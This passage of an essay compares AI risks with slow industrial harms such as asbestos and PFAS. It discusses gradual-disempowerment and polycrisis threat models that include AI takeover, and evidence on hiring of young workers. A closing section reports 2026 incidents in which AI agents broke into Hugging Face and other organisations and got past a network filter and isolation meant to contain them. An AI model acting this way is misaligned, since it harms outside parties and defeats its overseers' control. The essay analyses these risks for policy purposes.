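Dynamite, patented in 1867, was a construction tool, but within three years Prussia used it as a weapon against French forts. France had no supply of its own because its government was still settling the licences. Miller infers that defenders should have good AI tools too.

Only leaded petrol resembles the four materials. A General Motors chemist found in 1921 that lead stopped engines from knocking. The physician Alice Hamilton warned in 1925 that leaded petrol was a public health hazard, but it remained standard for about fifty years. Miller's lesson is to listen to critics before a product becomes widespread. He compares leaded petrol with an Amazon recruitment program that was trained on ten years of mostly male applications and learned to mark women down.

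Miller's set helps correct for the choice of four slow poisons. His three products needed different remedies, and a government prepared only for slow harm would have been useless against mustard gas. His advice on dynamite calls for wide access and his advice on mustard gas calls for tight control, so the two conflict whenever one AI system is both a useful tool and a possible weapon.

### AI and the four materials compared

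| Feature | DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Years to decades | Hundreds of millions of users in under three years |
| Latency | Almost none for eggshells, about forty years for mesothelioma | None for many faults, unknown for effects on skills and institutions |
| Victims | Often scattered, sometimes concentrated | Often scattered, but software can keep records |
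| Private knowledge | Companies held animal tests and workers' records | Companies hold usage records and internal tests, though outsiders can test many products |
| Withdrawal | Quick for DDT on a marsh, very hard for PFOS | Quick for a hosted model, almost impossible for a released one |

AI has spread much faster than any of the four materials. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Researchers can detect a rare effect sooner when more people are exposed, but fast spread also removes the comparison group. Ratcliffe could weigh eggshells from before 1947, and the Taiwanese doctors could compare poisoned families with their neighbours. In 2030, someone studying how chatbots affect teenagers' writing may struggle to find teenagers who haven't used one, and will need writing samples from before 2022.

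Latency is the feature that varies most between uses of AI. A biased face-recognition program is biased from the day it goes on sale, and anyone with a varied set of photographs can detect the bias. Effects that work by changing people might take decades to appear. Doctors who train with a diagnostic program may be less able to spot its mistakes, but a hospital would only discover this after the doctors who trained without it had retired. Nobody has shown that such an effect will be large. Researchers could count the tumours asbestos caused, but they have to agree on what to measure before they can study lost skills.

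Critics who accuse AI companies of keeping knowledge of harms private often cite the tobacco industry. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, accuses AI companies of knowingly misleading the public, and cites the European Environment Agency's case histories as evidence of a long pattern. Because those cases were hand-picked, they show that companies can behave this way but not how often they do. Evidence about particular firms is better. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had noticed bias in its recruitment program in 2015, three years before the public heard of it. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the program to evaluate candidates.

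Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI companies are doing something new by talking about the end of civilization, which he believes distracts politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Cigarette makers, by contrast, met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and agreed to call for more research. Meta and YouTube still use that defence, and argued in a recent trial that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. Kayser-Bril's evidence about AI companies is mostly about timing and the executives' behaviour. Some executives called for a pause in March 2023 but didn't pause their own work. That is reason to doubt their sincerity, but many researchers with no shares in an AI company have the same fears. If he is right about the distraction, though, slow harms could go unexamined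 even while people are discussing AI risk.

### Models that vanish and models that nobody can recall

Most people use AI models that run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can change them at any time, whereas a manufacturer could not change PCBs it had already sold. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, found that it had become far too flattering, and began reversing the update three days after releasing it.

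Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can copy and run it. They can't recall the copies or force anyone to install a fix, and users with modest skills can remove the safeguards. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was released this way in 2022. Its makers had drawn its training data from a public data set in which Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in December 2023. One of the companies behind the model removed its official copy from the main download site in August 2024, but other copies still circulate.

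In one sense released weights are more persistent than any chemical, because a copied file doesn't decay. But a file does nothing until somebody runs it, whereas PCBs in a whale's blubber can harm it without any further human action. People also move to better models within months, so the use of an old model can fall quickly even though copies remain. For ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, these differences make released models much less worrying than PCBs. They offer little protection against deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a model without safeguards needs only one copy and will keep an old one if it still works.

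Frequent replacement also makes slow harms harder to study. If a company changes its model every few months, a three-year study will describe a product that nobody uses any more. AI companies can then blame bad results on last year's model, much as asbestos manufacturers blamed the factories of the past. Sometimes they will be right. But if an effect comes from relying on chatbots in general, and every new version is at least as convenient as the last, replacing the model won't remove it.

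### Three accounts of gradual catastrophe

The comparisons so far concern serious harms short of the end of civilization. According to three recent accounts, gradual harms could also end civilization. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI like a separate species, but this objection doesn't refute the three accounts because none of them depends on a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine.

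The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which an AI system causes a catastrophe abruptly, from accumulative risk. In the second, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. She illustrates the idea with an admittedly speculative scenario set in 2040.

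Societies also repair themselves, so the argument depends on how long the damage lasts, as with the stock of a chemical in the environment. The damage from disinformation campaigns levels off if voters recover within a year, but keeps growing if lost trust takes a generation to return. Kasirzadeh's account would be easier to test if someone measured the recovery time for even one of the harms she describes. Without such measurements, almost any social trouble can count as accumulation, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

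*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives a more specific mechanism. Firms and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, that dependence weakens, and institutions can drift away from what people want without anyone intending it. Drift in one institution can worsen drift in another, as when rich companies use their money to shape the law. Each step looks like an ordinary gain in efficiency, and a country or company that refuses it may fall behind its competitors.

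Critics can reply that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them. If AI systems do what their users ask, people could also use them to notice the drift and plan a response. This reply is strongest for the early stages, while people still have the power to act on a warning. Pensioners may be a poor guide to the later stages, because the working population still pays the taxes and staffs the police. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible pressure but don't establish that it would outweigh the laws and elections that counter it.

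The most careful statement comes from Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of troubles that make one another worse. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, that change will be slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody will build an AI with insatiable goals. He then makes three claims:

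1. AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
2. These harms will interact, and the total will be much worse than the sum of the parts.
3. The result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Bales supports it mainly by arguing that some harms make a society less able to deal with any harm. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, while disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. The rich may not notice, because they can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes. Bales describes three ways this could lead to catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control, competition could lead people to hand most decisions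 to AI systems that serve narrow goals, or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthy one would have resisted.

An invented example shows how much interactions between harms can change the total. Suppose there are ten harms, each of which would do 10 units of damage alone, so the total without interactions is 100. If each harm makes each of the others 20 percent worse, every harm does 10 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 28 units of damage, and the total is 280. If each one instead prompts precautions that reduce each of the others by 5 percent, every harm does 10 × (1 − 9 × 0.05) = 5.5 units, and the total is 55.

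Among industrial materials, one harm has sometimes worsened another and sometimes helped reveal another. If the effects of asbestos and smoking on lung cancer simply added up, people exposed to both would have about 14 times the risk of people exposed to neither, but they have more than 50 times the risk. Alarm about DDT, by contrast, led to funding for the Swedish measurements that also revealed PCB contamination.

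Bales acknowledges that interactions can reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, but he concentrates on cases where things go badly because those are the ones he wants to understand. That is reasonable because his purpose is to show that the scenario deserves study. He doesn't claim that it is more likely than not, and the paper shouldn't be read as estimating its probability. His three assumptions apply only at the start. Two of his routes end with an extreme concentration of power or with AI systems running society, which the assumptions initially rule out, so he has to explain how a fairly normal world would get there.

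### A gap in young people's employment

There is already data on one possible slow harm from AI, lower employment among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen report that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, are those in which AI can do many of the tasks.

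They first reported the gap in August 2025, putting it at 13 percent based on monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The two figures may not be exactly comparable. They compared workers within the same firm, so that a firm's general troubles would affect both groups and cancel out. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline, which fits the theory that AI replaces what people learn from books more easily than what they learn on the job.

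The timing is the main problem. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in the middle of the steepest rise in American interest rates for forty years. Technology firms had overhired during the pandemic, and a tax change that took effect in 2022 had made software development more expensive. Comparing workers within a firm doesn't fully solve this, because firms that are cutting costs often stop hiring beginners first. However, the gap seems to have widened after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024 and Congress reversed most of the tax change in July 2025. That counts somewhat against interest rates and the tax change as explanations, though hiring can take years to recover.

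Evidence from Denmark points the other way. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official employment records, and reported in 2025 that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours. They could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. The surveys were from 2023 and 2024, so they could have missed a later change, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

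Even an abrupt change in hiring would be hard to see at first. Suppose firms hire young workers at 22 and keep them until they turn 26, then permanently cut hiring by a fifth. After a year, there are fewer 22-year-olds but as many older workers as before, so the whole group is 5 percent smaller, which could easily be an ordinary fluctuation. The group is 10 percent smaller after two years, and the full 20 percent drop takes four.

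The victims would also be hard to find. An employer that doesn't advertise a job doesn't have to dismiss anyone, and no unsuccessful graduate can prove that AI was the reason. The harm could still last. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found that Canadian graduates who entered the labour market in a recession earned about 9 percent less at first and took about ten years to catch up. If firms stop training beginners, they may also run short of experienced staff in the 2030s, long after they made that decision.

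Yet the first warning that AI may be reducing the hiring of beginners came less than three years after ChatGPT's release, because a payroll company had been recording every month who worked where. That is far better than anyone managed for PCBs or PFAS. Establishing the cause remains difficult, and economists may still be arguing about it when employers have settled into hiring fewer beginners.

### Break-ins that came to light quickly

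In 2026 the public learned of several sudden AI failures within days or months of when they happened. The best known involved AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

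| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face discloses it on 16 July, and OpenAI traces it to its agents on 20 July | Days |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during faulty tests | From April | 30 July | Up to about four months |
| An OpenAI agent in training gets past a network filter | 20 September | By 25 September | Days |

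The Hugging Face dates come from *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, the Anthropic dates from Anadolu Agency, and the dates for the September incident from the Press Trust of India.

These delays are much shorter than the decades that passed with asbestos or PFAS, and they are some evidence of openness, since two of the three disclosures came from the company responsible. They are weaker evidence that anyone would notice a gradual harm. Hugging Face was a single victim that knew its own computers, could see that someone had broken in, and had digital traces to follow. A school whose pupils are slowly learning less has none of those advantages. Anthropic's case also shows that even a sudden event can remain undisclosed for months. The table includes only incidents that somebody found.

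Chemical harms were divided in the same way. In December 1984 a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, leaked a poisonous gas that killed thousands of people, and the news spread worldwide within days. That same year DuPont tested tap water near its Teflon factory in West Virginia and found PFOA, but the people who drank the water first heard about it in 2000. A newspaper reader in 1985 who concluded from Bhopal that chemical disasters come to light at once would have been wrong.

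Reporting rules for AI are suited to sudden disasters like Bhopal. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. That deadline works well for break-ins, but a slow harm can take decades to discover, and the law doesn't require anyone to look for one.
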